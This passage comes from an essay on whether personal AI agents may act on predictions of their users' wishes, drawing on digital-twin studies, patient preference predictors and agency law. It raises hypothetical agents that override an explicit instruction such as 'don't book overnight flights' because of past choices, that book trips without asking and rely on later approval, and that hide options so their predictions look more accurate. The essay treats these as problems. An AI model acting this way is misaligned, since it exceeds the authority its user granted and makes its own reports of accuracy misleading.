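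The researchers then had a system learn from other people and other products which survey answers mattered for shopping, and when. The system selected seven questions about spending restraint and a taste for distinctive brands. With only those answers and the learned rules, accuracy rose to 62.3% and 62.6%, while people matched their own choices 85% of the time. If choices are again assumed to be independent, a twin with this accuracy would predict ten purchases in a row correctly less than 1% of the time, compared with about 20% for people repeating their own decisions.

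### Telling an agent or showing it

A person can also tell an agent what she wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an agent learns more from written instructions or from watching someone choose. Economists call what people say they want "stated preferences" and what their choices indicate "revealed preferences."

In one study, 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. One agent received only the 13 choices and another only the instructions. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves. The agent with the past choices matched 74% of the new ones, the agent with the instructions matched 71%, and an agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65%. An agent given just two past choices did as well as the one given instructions,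 provided that those two choices weren't easy.

Ellis and Huang trace the gap largely to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's 13 choices, an agent using them matched the person 73% of the time, about as well as an agent given the choices themselves. So the preferences could be put into words, but most people didn't do it well. Instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than the human ones, though, so the result depended on which model wrote them.

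The advantage of choices was greatest for people whose preferences didn't fit standard economic theory. Someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Under expected utility theory, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change the preference, but it often does. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences have more parts to explain, while a choice combines those parts without the person having to explain them.

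People were also poor judges of which agent was more accurate for them. Excluding ties, 56% chose correctly, a result the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

The participants in this experiment knew that their choices would guide an agent, so the result doesn't show that agents should watch people more and ask them less. The traveller who bought nine cheap tickets, by contrast, was trying to get to nine places and wasn't telling anyone how to book the tenth. When she gives an instruction, she knows she is doing so and can word it carefully, limit it or take it back. The data that predict her best may be data she never offered as an instruction.

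Much of that data already exists. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose their German panel because it resembles the data companies hold in customer records, loyalty programs and repeat surveys. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of everyday computer use, collected with consent, to improve predictions of behaviour. A shop or an airline could build a model of a customer from its own records, even if the customer had never dealt with an agent.

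The two kinds of evidence often complement each other. For example, the traveller's past bookings help show what she meant by "under $3,000". It is harder to know what to do when her history conflicts with what she said.

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, an agent given a person's past choices and an agent given her written instructions disagreed about a quarter of the time. When the researchers gave both to one agent, the result in these cases depended partly on the underlying model. The agent followed the instructions 67% of the time on Claude and 49% on GPT-5.4.

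The record of past choices was only slightly more accurate. Each lottery question had two options, so whenever the agents disagreed, exactly one was right. They disagreed on 25% of questions and the record led by three points overall, so it was right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements, or 56%. That is a weak reason to override an explicit instruction, especially since only the instruction was meant to authorize anything.

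Research on twins can encourage the habit of doubting what people say about themselves. One of the prompts that Ye and colleagues used told the model to look for conflicts between what people said and what they chose, because "The gap is the signal." It also told the model to give less weight to people's descriptions of themselves if they seemed keen to make a good impression. This is reasonable to try when the goal is prediction, although letting the model make bolder inferences did not detectably improve accuracy. A personal agent that read its user's instructions the same way could treat "don't book overnight flights" as a claim about her character, and then book one because she had taken three before.

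### When a prediction changes the choice

Tests of digital twins normally don't show people the predictions of their answers, but a personal agent's user sees its suggestions and may know that it has a model of her. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied what happens when people believe an AI has already predicted their choice.

One experiment adapted Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle, using real money. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before the choice, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking box B alone. But a participant who thinks the AI knows what she will do may reason that if she takes only box B, it will be full.

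In the first two experiments, 41% to 45% of people gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had made the prediction. When a random device filled the box, 15% to 26% did. Overall, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. The AI hadn't predicted anything, and participants had no information about how accurate it was.

Predictions from human experts also have this effect. In imagined situations such as a job interview or a mobile data coupon, people made the equivalent choice 10.6% of the time with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's.

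In a final experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result each time. The AI's prediction for each person stayed the same, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their choices. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of it looks like ordinary learning, since the rise came from people the AI always predicted would take both boxes. That prediction kept box B empty, which made taking the sure dollar a sensible response and so helped make the prediction true.

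A personal agent can make its predictions look more accurate by deciding which options to show. Suppose it predicts that a traveller won't pay extra for a direct flight and shows her only flights with a connection. She picks one, and her record now contains another connecting flight. The agent's measured accuracy would improve even if she would gladly have paid for the direct flight. To find out, someone would have to show her the options the agent expected her to reject.

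### From survey answers to real decisions

Nearly all of these scores come from questions with a fixed set of answers. Jia and colleagues deliberately excluded open-ended questions, and Toubia and colleagues scored only yes-or-no answers and answers they could turn into numbers. A survey writer has already decided what to ask and which answers to allow. An agent arranging a holiday has to notice that a choice exists, find the options and work out which differences matter to the traveller. A twin could choose well between two hotels and still fail to consider what the traveller cared about most, such as whether her mother could manage the stairs.

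Two hours of interview improved predictions of what people said about politics and religion, but not of what they did with money. In Park and colleagues' economic games, participants made choices with real money, such as how much to share with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices were off by 0.27 on average when they had only demographic facts and by 0.29 when they also had interviews and surveys. Guessing the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and when participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins also favored maximizing earnings more than the participants did.

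Twins can make a similar mistake on questions about serious risks. Toubia and colleagues asked people to imagine a flu with a 10% chance of killing them and a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. Taking the vaccine gives better odds of survival, so an agent might help a person by pointing that out, but the twins failed to predict what many of these people would choose.

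Predictions about new kinds of decision are even harder to test. Deng and colleagues claim only that their method works for new people and products within the same shopping task. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion may do little to predict choices about exercise. Someone buying her first house or choosing care for a parent may have made no similar decision for a twin to learn from.

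An average score also counts every mistake equally. A twin that is right about 95 small purchases and wrong about five leases scores 95%, the same as one that is right about all the leases and wrong about five cartons of juice.

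## What has medicine learned from deciding for people who cannot decide?

Hospitals often have to act on predictions about patients who can't correct those predictions. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 47.4% of patients aged 65 and over needed a surrogate's help with decisions 48 hours after entering hospital. Doctors, families and courts have therefore argued for decades about what such patients would want and who may decide for them.

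### Directives, substituted judgment and best interests

Suppose a man in a coma needs dialysis. An advance directive is a document in which a competent person says how doctors should treat them if they later can't decide. If the man refused dialysis in one, he has already made the decision himself. If he left no directive, a surrogate usually applies substituted judgment, which means choosing what he would have chosen. According to one standard text, surrogates should imagine that the patient "miraculously were to awaken for a few moments" and ask what he would choose. Under the best-interests standard, the decision depends on whether dialysis would do him more good than harm, regardless of what he would have chosen.

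TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025) describes the usual order for making decisions on a patient's behalf. Doctors first follow the patient's directive, if there is one, and otherwise the patient's presumed wishes as relatives or legal representatives understand them. If an emergency leaves no time to find out those wishes, doctors act in the patient's best interests.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, point out that many people never write an advance directive and that no directive can cover every situation. In such cases, most US states have doctors turn to a surrogate, either someone the patient named or the next person on a legal list of relatives.

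Substituted judgment comes close to being a social rule that gives authority to a prediction. A daughter's estimate of what her father would have wanted can determine whether doctors start dialysis. But the rule applies only when he can't decide and has left no clear instructions, and it has a particular person make the estimate rather than giving the decision to whoever can predict him best.

### How well relatives guess

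Shalowitz and Wendler had earlier reviewed 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices. Researchers in these studies described hypothetical illnesses to patients and asked which treatments they would want. They separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke had left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, with recovery unlikely, and the question was whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stopped.

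The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68% of the time. Randomly guessing whether a patient would accept or refuse a treatment would be right 50% of the time.

Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted their treatment wishes no more accurately than surrogates the law assigned, and discussing those wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors' predictions were less accurate than surrogates'. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates would be even less accurate in a real crisis, when they are frightened and have to take in unfamiliar medical facts.

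Relatives may make these errors partly because they assume that others share their views. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, studied 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children at a hospital in Riyadh. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life by importance, then ranked them again as they thought their relative would. The predictions correlated at 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking, but at only 0.42 with the relative's actual ranking. The latter correlation fell to 0.26 after the researchers removed what the predictor's own views could explain. Three quarters of the participants had said they were familiar or very familiar with their relative's healthcare preferences. Most were young and healthy, so families who have lived with a long illness might do better.

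Deciding can also cause relatives serious distress. Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of surrogates for intensive care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who had made end-of-life decisions. A good predictor might therefore help relatives as well as patients.

### From population statistics to a model of the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could match the surrogates' accuracy. Surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and refuse it otherwise. They applied this rule to those scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough information. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates 78.4%. Both scores were probably high because these scenarios were easier than the ones left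 out.

The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet it predicted as well as people who had often known the patient for decades. Few people would conclude that the rule has as good a claim to decide as the patient's daughter, so the result is hard to reconcile with the view that relatives should decide because they predict best.

The researchers proposed turning the rule into software that would compare a patient with similar people. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia while they had advanced Alzheimer's disease, the software would predict that a man in this group would refuse them too. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler later developed this idea into the patient preference predictor, which would use a large survey to link people's treatment choices to facts such as age and sex.

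*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a predictor based on the individual patient, called the P4. It starts with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months after her heart stopped. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population model might show that most young women like her would refuse it, while a P4 might predict from her own writing that she would probably accept it.

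The P4 would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, which could include emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and even shopping history, ideally with permission the patient gave while competent. Developers could give medical material more weight than shopping records by training the model on it more often. The P4 would estimate which treatment the patient wanted, how strongly she wanted it, and how she would want others to make the decision.

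Nobody has yet published a full test of a P4, but Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues have built a related system. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents it as the first proof of concept for a machine-learning preference predictor. The researchers tried several techniques on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues to their critics, reports that the system's average accuracy reached 70.6%. That is close to the 68% for human surrogates, although the two figures come from different people and questions.

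The same reply suggests that a P4 might reach "something like 85% accuracy", based on the interview study by Park and colleagues. But that 85% is normalized accuracy, and the model matched only about 68% of people's answers, so 85% is the wrong figure to compare with a relative's 68%. The matching 68% figures don't show that a P4 would only equal a relative, because the study's questions were about social attitudes and often had more than two possible answers.

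### Training an agent to speak for you

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) let people try training ACPAgent, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to make medical decisions for them. They recruited 15 people aged 40 or over in Singapore, most of whom had seen a relative or close friend through a serious illness. Participants told the agent what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer.

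Each participant then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed. For each one, they decided whether they would want CPR, an attempt to restart a stopped heart. After deciding, they saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons, said whether they agreed, and could correct the agent before the next scenario.

Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite, so the agent matched only 56 of the 75 choices people made on their own, or about 75%. The published answers show that giving everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53. The study was too small for a difference of three to mean much, and its main purpose was to learn how people would want to use such an agent.

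The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret. The agent may have reminded people of something they cared about, or its confident explanation may have persuaded them. A conscious participant can think it over and change her mind again, but if she were unconscious, the explanation could persuade only her family or doctors.

Participants wanted the agent to do different jobs. Some wanted it to ask questions that would help them work out their preferences, and others wanted to rehearse hard decisions with it or use it to start a conversation with ageing parents. A few wanted a legal proxy that could defend their wishes against relatives or doctors. One woman said she would trust the agent over a doctor because she expected the doctor to be obliged to perform CPR. Others would let the agent speak for them only if a human approved the final decision. One man agreed with the agent in four of the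 five scenarios but thought a decision about life support was too painful to leave to the agent.

Another man gave a good reason to want a proxy. His mother had asked for a quiet death, but in the panic of her final hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. She had already made her decision, so she needed someone to repeat it accurately, not predict it. Sim and colleagues suggest a role between tool and proxy, in which the agent would act as an advocate and present the patient's wishes and reasons while humans kept oversight.

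### Whose reasons does a predictor use?

Critics of the population predictor say that predicting a patient's choice accurately isn't enough to respect her. They argue that a decision made for her should rest on reasons she would have recognized as her own, and that a statistic about other people of her age and education isn't such a reason, even if the prediction is right.

One ACPAgent participant shows why reasons matter. She was a widow who thought CPR wasn't very effective but wanted it in most of the scenarios so that her children would know someone had tried. A model based only on her chances of recovery would probably predict her answer incorrectly. If it instead predicted correctly because most widows said yes, the prediction would still not reflect her concern for her children.

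Earp and his coauthors designed the P4 partly to meet this objection by drawing on the patient's own words and choices. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that this doesn't work. If the patient's messages and records show what she wanted, her family and doctors should read them directly, because fine-tuning loses information about when she wrote something, to whom, and whether she was joking. If the records don't show what she wanted, the model relies on patterns in other people's writing, as the population predictor does, but may still sound like her.

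Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date, source and context of each. Statements for and against the treatment would appear separately. The next of kin would then decide with the doctors.

Earp and colleagues offer a partial answer in their reply. They imagine a P4 that cites an email a man named John sent to a friend in 1990. John was upset that the friend's father could no longer communicate after a stroke, and wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. Relatives could then weigh the email against everything else they knew about him. This makes the P4 more useful, but most of that usefulness comes from the email, which a search tool could have found without the risk of inventing it.

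Marchegiani's argument seems strongest when a single clear statement exists. It is weaker when the evidence is many small clues, such as remarks about independence, religion and a brother's illness, none of them decisive alone. A model might combine these better than an exhausted family could. But relatives would find its inference much harder to check than one email, and nobody has yet shown that a P4 can make such inferences reliably.

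Before they built their own predictor, Starke and Jox also objected that respecting a patient requires understanding the personal reasoning behind her preferences, which people gain through a shared life and a language model can't have. Earp and colleagues reply that a family can respect a grandfather's refusal of treatment in a coma without knowing exactly why he refused it. They also doubt that relatives often understand a patient's reasons, since relatives predict patients' choices with low accuracy.

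The reply works well when the grandfather's preference clearly covers the situation. But suppose he refused breathing machines because he dreaded spending months on one, and his doctors now want to use one for two days. His family would need to know his reason to judge whether the refusal still applies. *Patient preference predictors revisited* makes a related criticism of models that ignore setting, timing and relationships, using intensive care for severe brain injuries as its example.

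It is also unclear what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues accept the philosopher Ben Schwan's argument that it should identify the treatment most consistent with a patient's values, even if fear or weakness of will would have made her choose another. Like Enoch, they would give an unconscious patient an intravenous drug she had refused only because she was terrified of needles. But they also propose testing predictors against the choices that competent people say they would make. Under that test, a predictor that correctly recommended the drug would be marked wrong because it didn't match the patient's choice.

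### When a prediction starts to feel like an order

A family could easily come to treat a predictor's answer as final. If a surrogate's job is to choose what the patient would have chosen, and the hospital has a tool that estimates this better than she can, she may wonder what is left for her to decide. Some critics of the P4 worry that a direct, numerical answer would be hard to resist. Others worry that a surrogate who disagreed with it would face a higher burden of proof.

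Earp and colleagues would make the P4 optional, and hospital policy would keep humans responsible for the decision. Families would receive counselling on how the P4 works and could choose not to see its prediction. The researchers note that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors. Having to explain a disagreement with the P4 might help a son or daughter notice that money or grief is influencing the choice.

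These safeguards would reduce the pressure but not remove it. A daughter who declined to see the prediction could still wonder later whether it would have agreed with her. If she saw it and disagreed, she would have to explain herself to doctors and perhaps to a brother who agreed with it. Howard and colleagues suggest using the prediction as a "soft default", where doctors would propose the predicted treatment and proceed with it unless the surrogate objected. That might comfort a surrogate who had no idea what to do, but it would put the burden of objecting on any surrogate who wanted something else.

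Much of the pressure to follow a tool's prediction of what a patient would have chosen comes from the standard of substituted judgment, which requires surrogates to try to make that same choice. Under a pure best-interests standard, the prediction would be useful evidence about her values, but nobody would have a duty to follow it. Even under substituted judgment, someone has to judge whether the prediction is good enough and fits the case, and the tool's accuracy doesn't determine who that should be.

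### Entrusting a decision

Patients may care about who decides for them as well as what that person decides. In *Autonomy, shared agency and prediction*, the philosopher Sungwoo Um argues that a patient who names a surrogate gives her responsibility for important decisions and trusts her to handle them well. Many accounts of surrogate decision-making treat the surrogate only as the person most likely to know what the patient would prefer.

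Um's account makes better sense of the finding that surrogates chosen by patients predict no better than those assigned by law. If patients were only trying to pick the best guesser, they would seem to be bad at it. But a woman might name her sister while knowing that an old friend would guess her wishes more accurately. She may want someone who will question the doctors, notice when she is in pain, and change course if a treatment goes badly. She may also just want her sister to decide, and the friend's better guesses wouldn't give the friend that responsibility.

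Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates about predictors. All had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Of the 26, 21 would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. Some liked the idea of a starting point for their own thinking, and one woman, who was deciding for her husband of more than 60 years, said it might reassure people that they weren't alone. Of the five who didn't support it, at least two thought surrogates should choose what was medically best rather than what the patient would have chosen.

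Yet 24 of the 26 said that the surrogate should decide whether to use the predictor. They mainly argued that surrogates are responsible for the decision and so should control how they make it. Several also feared that, without this control, hospitals might use predictors to deny patients expensive care. The study found its small, urban sample through doctors who already knew the surrogates, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

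In earlier research that Howard and colleagues cite, most patients preferred methods that predicted their wishes more accurately over methods that spared their families stress. So most would probably want a surrogate to use an accurate predictor, even if the surrogate disliked it. But most patients also want their loved ones to make the decisions. These wishes are compatible if a patient wants her husband to decide after looking at the best evidence of what she would have chosen.

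The surrogates seem right that it would be unfair to hold a husband responsible for a decision while letting a machine make it. But their argument seems incomplete, because his responsibility is to his wife and doesn't free him to ignore what she wanted. If she had said in writing that he should consult a predictor, he would need a good reason not to. Earp and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they would make a P4 the presumptive option if the patient was known to have wanted it.

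Predicting how a patient wanted decisions made for her can't settle who should make them. The 2024 proposal would have the P4 estimate this, along with how she wanted others to work out her preferences. In principle, it could then predict that she would want doctors to use a P4. That prediction might be useful evidence if she had left a vague note about trusting technology. But if she had never said anything about it, doctors would be relying on one of the tool's own predictions to justify using it.

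Relatives are also poor at guessing how much say a person would want their family to have in medical decisions. Hammami and colleagues asked people this about a decision on surgery, and their relatives predicted the answer correctly only 47% of the time. This is a good reason for people to say, while they still can, who should decide.

In *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice*, Funer and Hempeler argue that acting on a patient's deliberate statements respects her autonomy more robustly than acting on even a highly accurate prediction. They accept that predictors may help when no such statement exists, but want more investment in digital tools that help people write advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigning have persuaded too few people to write them. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the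 end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Some patients have neither a directive nor a relative to ask, so a prediction may be the only personal evidence their doctors have.

The bioethicists Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style proposed combining the two approaches. A P4 could draft a directive while the person was still competent, for her to edit and approve. Her approval would turn the draft from a forecast into her instruction, even if she hadn't changed a word. For this to work, she has to read the draft critically, but the nine changes of mind in the ACPAgent study suggest that a well-written draft might influence what she decides she wants.

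### Why a personal agent can usually ask

Doctors use substituted judgment because they can't ask the patient. They often can't check the prediction later either, since the patient may die or may recover with changed views. The holiday traveller can read a message and tell her agent that it has guessed wrong. If the agent acted on a prediction when it could have asked her, it would be using a method designed for people who can no longer decide for themselves, even though she can.

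Doctors also can't avoid the decision by waiting, because withholding dialysis from a man in a coma affects him as much as giving it. If the traveller's agent does nothing about the Lisbon fare, she may miss a cheap flight, but she keeps her money and can book another trip.

The closest parallel to a patient who cannot decide is a traveller who cannot be reached when something urgent happens. The law of agency has its own rules for this situation, but even the traveller will usually be back in touch within hours. If doctors expected a patient to wake in an hour and her treatment could safely wait, they would have little reason to consult her daughter or a P4 instead of asking her when she woke.

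## Where does an agent's authority come from, and how far does it reach?

The law of agency covers people who could decide for themselves but want someone else to act for them. A patient in a coma, by contrast, can't appoint anyone, so the law has to name someone to decide for her. Courts have spent centuries working out what a broker, a ship's captain or a company manager may do in another person's name, and their rules are the most developed account of what it takes to act for someone.

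### What makes someone an agent

American lawyers usually start with the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that courts often follow although no legislature enacted it. Section 1.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, so the agent must act loyally for the principal. It arises when the principal shows the agent that she agrees to the agent acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so.

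The principal has to show her assent. A wish she keeps to herself does not make anyone her agent, even if it is strong and easy to guess. The airline with a perfect model of the traveller does not meet this requirement, because she has never shown the airline that she wants it to buy tickets for her.

The agent has to agree too. A woman who emails her brother asking him to sell her car hasn't made him her agent if he never reads the email. If he does read it, he could accept without a word by advertising the car. It is doubtful whether software can agree to anything, which is one reason lawyers dispute its legal status.

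Control means that the principal can keep giving instructions after appointing the agent. A trustee who manages money for a child acts for the child's benefit but doesn't take the child's orders, so the trustee isn't the child's agent. A daughter who decides for her unconscious father is in a similar position, since he can't correct her. The traveller can in principle correct her software, but she has little chance to do so when it makes a booking in four seconds at three in the morning.

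Acting on someone's behalf also involves more than giving them what they want. A shop that sells the traveller a suitcase gives her what she wants, but it sells on its own account. If she sends a friend to buy the suitcase, the friend acts on her behalf.

### Express and implied authority

Actual authority rests on what the principal communicated to the agent. It is express when she puts it into words, as when the traveller says "book the 8:40 to Madrid". Courts can also infer it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists the factors they consider, including the parties' conduct, the agent's position, custom, and what an express instruction reasonably implies.

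The leading English example is *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead*, a 1967 Court of Appeal case. Mr Richards was chairman of Brayhead, a company with a stake in a struggling electronics firm called Perdio. Lord Suirdale ran Perdio, and Richards wanted him to put more of his own money into it, so Richards signed letters promising that Brayhead would cover Suirdale's losses. Perdio collapsed, Suirdale asked Brayhead to pay, and Brayhead replied that nobody had authorized Richards to sign.

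Brayhead was right that Richards had no express authority. No board resolution covered the letters, and a chairman can't make such contracts just because he is chairman. But Richards also ran the company from day to day. He had often committed it to deals on his own and told the board afterwards, and the directors had gone along with this for months. The court held that their conduct had given him actual authority.

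Implied authority also covers the steps necessary to carry out a task. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency*, a driver told to take a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, but not a gaming system.

An agent's authority is harder to judge when one act does two things. The same casebook describes Anne, the business manager of a photographer named Pat. Anne may endorse and deposit Pat's checks, but she understands that she may not make other agreements for Pat. A magazine sends a check with a line on the back saying that whoever endorses it releases all claims against the magazine. The casebook leaves the question to its readers, but it seems clear enough that Anne could deposit the check and had no actual authority to give up Pat's claims, because she knew that her authority was limited to banking.

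A personal agent has Anne's problem whenever a single button both completes a purchase and accepts a page of terms. Courts have been fairly favorable to sellers on this question. In *Dye v. Tamko*, a federal appeals court held homeowners to the terms on packs of roofing shingles that their roofers had ordered and opened. According to the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), the court cited a comment in the Restatement that people who want something done naturally want the incidental steps done too. Unlike Pat, the homeowners had set no limit that their roofers knew about.

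### How prediction enters the definition

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act that way. The belief must also be "in accordance with the principal's manifestations to the agent", meaning what she has communicated to it by words or conduct. The legal test for authority therefore includes an estimate of what the principal wants. This is a serious problem for the claim that prediction can't create authority, because authority might just be a well-founded prediction.

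Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* advises students to check separately whether the agent's belief is reasonable and whether it is based on the principal's manifestations. A better model of the traveller can make a belief about her more reasonable, but it can't supply a communication from her. Suppose two assistants know their manager equally well, and she asks one of them to order lunch for some visitors. Both can predict that she would choose the Lebanese restaurant, but only the assistant she asked may order from it on her account. He can use his prediction to choose the restaurant.

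An agent must also believe that the principal wants it to act, which is different from believing that she would say yes if it asked. A colleague might gladly lend you his book but resent your taking it without asking. Many of the forecasts a personal agent can make are about how a person would answer a question, not whether she wants the agent to act without asking.

Accuracy is also neither necessary nor sufficient for authority. Suppose the traveller writes "get me the early train". She has always used "early" for the 6:05, so the agent books that, but this time she meant the 7:10. The agent still had authority because it read her instruction reasonably. The airline with the perfect model has no authority, even though it guesses right every time.

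Prediction still matters, because Section 2.02 gives priority to any meaning that the agent knows the principal attaches to her words. If the agent knows of no such meaning, it should read them as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty of loyalty. An agent that knew what the traveller meant by "early" and ignored it would misread her instructions.

### An agent that has read everything

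Suppose the traveller has let a personal agent read ten years of her emails, texts and calendar entries. The messages are her own words, she chose to share them, and people can communicate assent by conduct. Someone could argue that she has communicated ten years of wishes to the agent, and that these authorise it to do almost anything she would like.

But section 2.01 refers to manifestations to the agent. When she wrote to a friend in 2021 that she would drop everything for a week in Lisbon, she was telling the friend how she felt about Lisbon. By connecting her mailbox, she did communicate something to the agent, most naturally that it may use her messages to do what she asks. Under section 2.02, the old email is a circumstance the agent knows about. It can help the agent interpret a request to book a holiday, but it isn't a request.

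*Hely-Hutchinson* complicates this reply, because Brayhead's directors never told Richards that he could sign. An agent can gain authority from its dealings with its principal without anyone stating it. Suppose the agent moves the traveller to an earlier flight whenever her connection looks tight, tells her each time, and never hears an objection. After a while it can reasonably conclude that she wants this. Unlike her email to the friend, her silence is a response to something the agent did, so it communicates something to the agent. It communicates much less if she hasn't noticed what the agent is doing. Richards reported to directors whose job was to supervise him, but a personal agent may report the change far down a daily summary, where she could easily miss it.

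A long record of approvals can also mislead. If the agent asks before each of 20 purchases and the traveller approves them all, it has good evidence that she says yes when asked, but hardly any that she wants it to stop asking. Brayhead's board, by contrast, had accepted deals that Richards made without asking, which was evidence that he didn't need to ask.

The distinction between interpreting a grant of authority and creating one is hardest to maintain when the principal tells the agent to rely on prediction. The traveller might tell her agent to use everything it knows about her and handle her travel as she would. Almost every decision would then depend on its model of her. Her instruction would still matter, because it limits the agent to travel and she can withdraw it. An instruction to "run my life the way I would" isn't limited to any one area, so the agent would decide what it covered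 almost entirely by predicting what she would do.

The law limits grants this broad. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many American states have adopted, an agent with general authority can't give away the principal's property or change who receives her life insurance unless the document expressly allows it. A son with a general power of attorney couldn't give his mother's house to his sister without that express permission, even if he were certain his mother would want it.

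The agent's belief must also be reasonable, and a model's predictions alone may not be accurate enough to make it so. An assistant who was wrong about purchases as often as the digital twins in Deng and colleagues' shopping experiment would have little basis for claiming to know which products his employer wanted.

### The nonrefundable fare

The traveller has told her agent to book a holiday for under $3,000, and the best flight it can find is nonrefundable. She hasn't mentioned refunds. Every ticket comes with conditions, so an agent with authority to buy one also has authority to accept some conditions, as the roofers did when they bought shingles. Whether it has authority to accept a nonrefundable ticket depends on what she said and what else it knows.

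The agent may often buy a nonrefundable ticket. If a refundable fare would push the trip over the user's $3,000 budget, the agent can hardly do what she asked without buying a nonrefundable one. If both kinds fit the budget, her nine earlier nonrefundable tickets are evidence of what she expects when she says "book". A human assistant who knew about them could reasonably buy the cheaper, nonrefundable fare.

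But suppose the assistant also knew that her leave kept shifting and that she had already lost two fares this year. The nine purchases show what she does when she sees the fare and takes the risk herself. They are weaker evidence that she wants someone else to take that risk for her, especially after those losses. If a refundable fare cost $30 more, the assistant would struggle to show that it reasonably believed she wanted the nonrefundable one.

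Section 8.09 requires an agent to follow the principal's lawful instructions. If she had told the agent to show her any fare before paying, it would have had to do so, whatever it had inferred from her nine tickets.

### Approval after the fact

Suppose the agent books the trip to the Lisbon wedding without asking. The traveller reads the confirmation and replies, "Perfect, thank you." She has ratified the booking, meaning she has approved an act the agent did without authority. Under the Restatement, ratification gives the act the same effect as if the agent had acted with authority. She could also ratify the booking by conduct, such as by checking in for the flight.

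Even when an agent is 95% sure that its user will approve a booking, she can refuse until she replies. Her approval also has to meet conditions that the agent can't meet for her. She must know the important facts, so a reply of "perfect" doesn't cover a no-refund clause that the confirmation left out. She must accept the whole transaction, so she can't keep a discounted hotel and reject the flight that came with it. And she must approve before the other side withdraws.

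Under these rules, an agent that acts because it expects approval bears the risk of being wrong. Singapore Law Watch explains that an agent who exceeds his actual authority can be liable to the third party for breach of his warranty of authority, an implied assurance that he had the authority he claimed. A human travel agent who acted on a guess that his client would approve might therefore have to compensate the airline himself. That risk gives him a good reason to call the client first, a reason software lacks because it has no money of its own to lose.

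Booking first also changes the traveller's decision. She could have turned Lisbon down by doing nothing, but now she has to cancel the trip and perhaps argue about a refund. Her thanks may show only that she would rather go than deal with cancelling.

### When nobody can reach the principal

Blycha and colleagues note that in narrow circumstances the law itself gives an agent authority, called agency of necessity, which doesn't depend on the principal's consent. English courts have traditionally asked whether the person who acted could have contacted the owner, needed to act to protect the owner's property, and acted in good faith for the owner's benefit.

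In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a strike held up a load of tomatoes at Weymouth, and the railway sold them locally because they were going bad. It had to compensate the owner because it could have contacted him first but didn't. In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924), London merchants sold furs they were holding for a buyer in Bucharest after the German occupation of Romania cut off contact. The court held that no necessity had justified the sale. Furs keep well, so the merchants could have stored them until the war ended.

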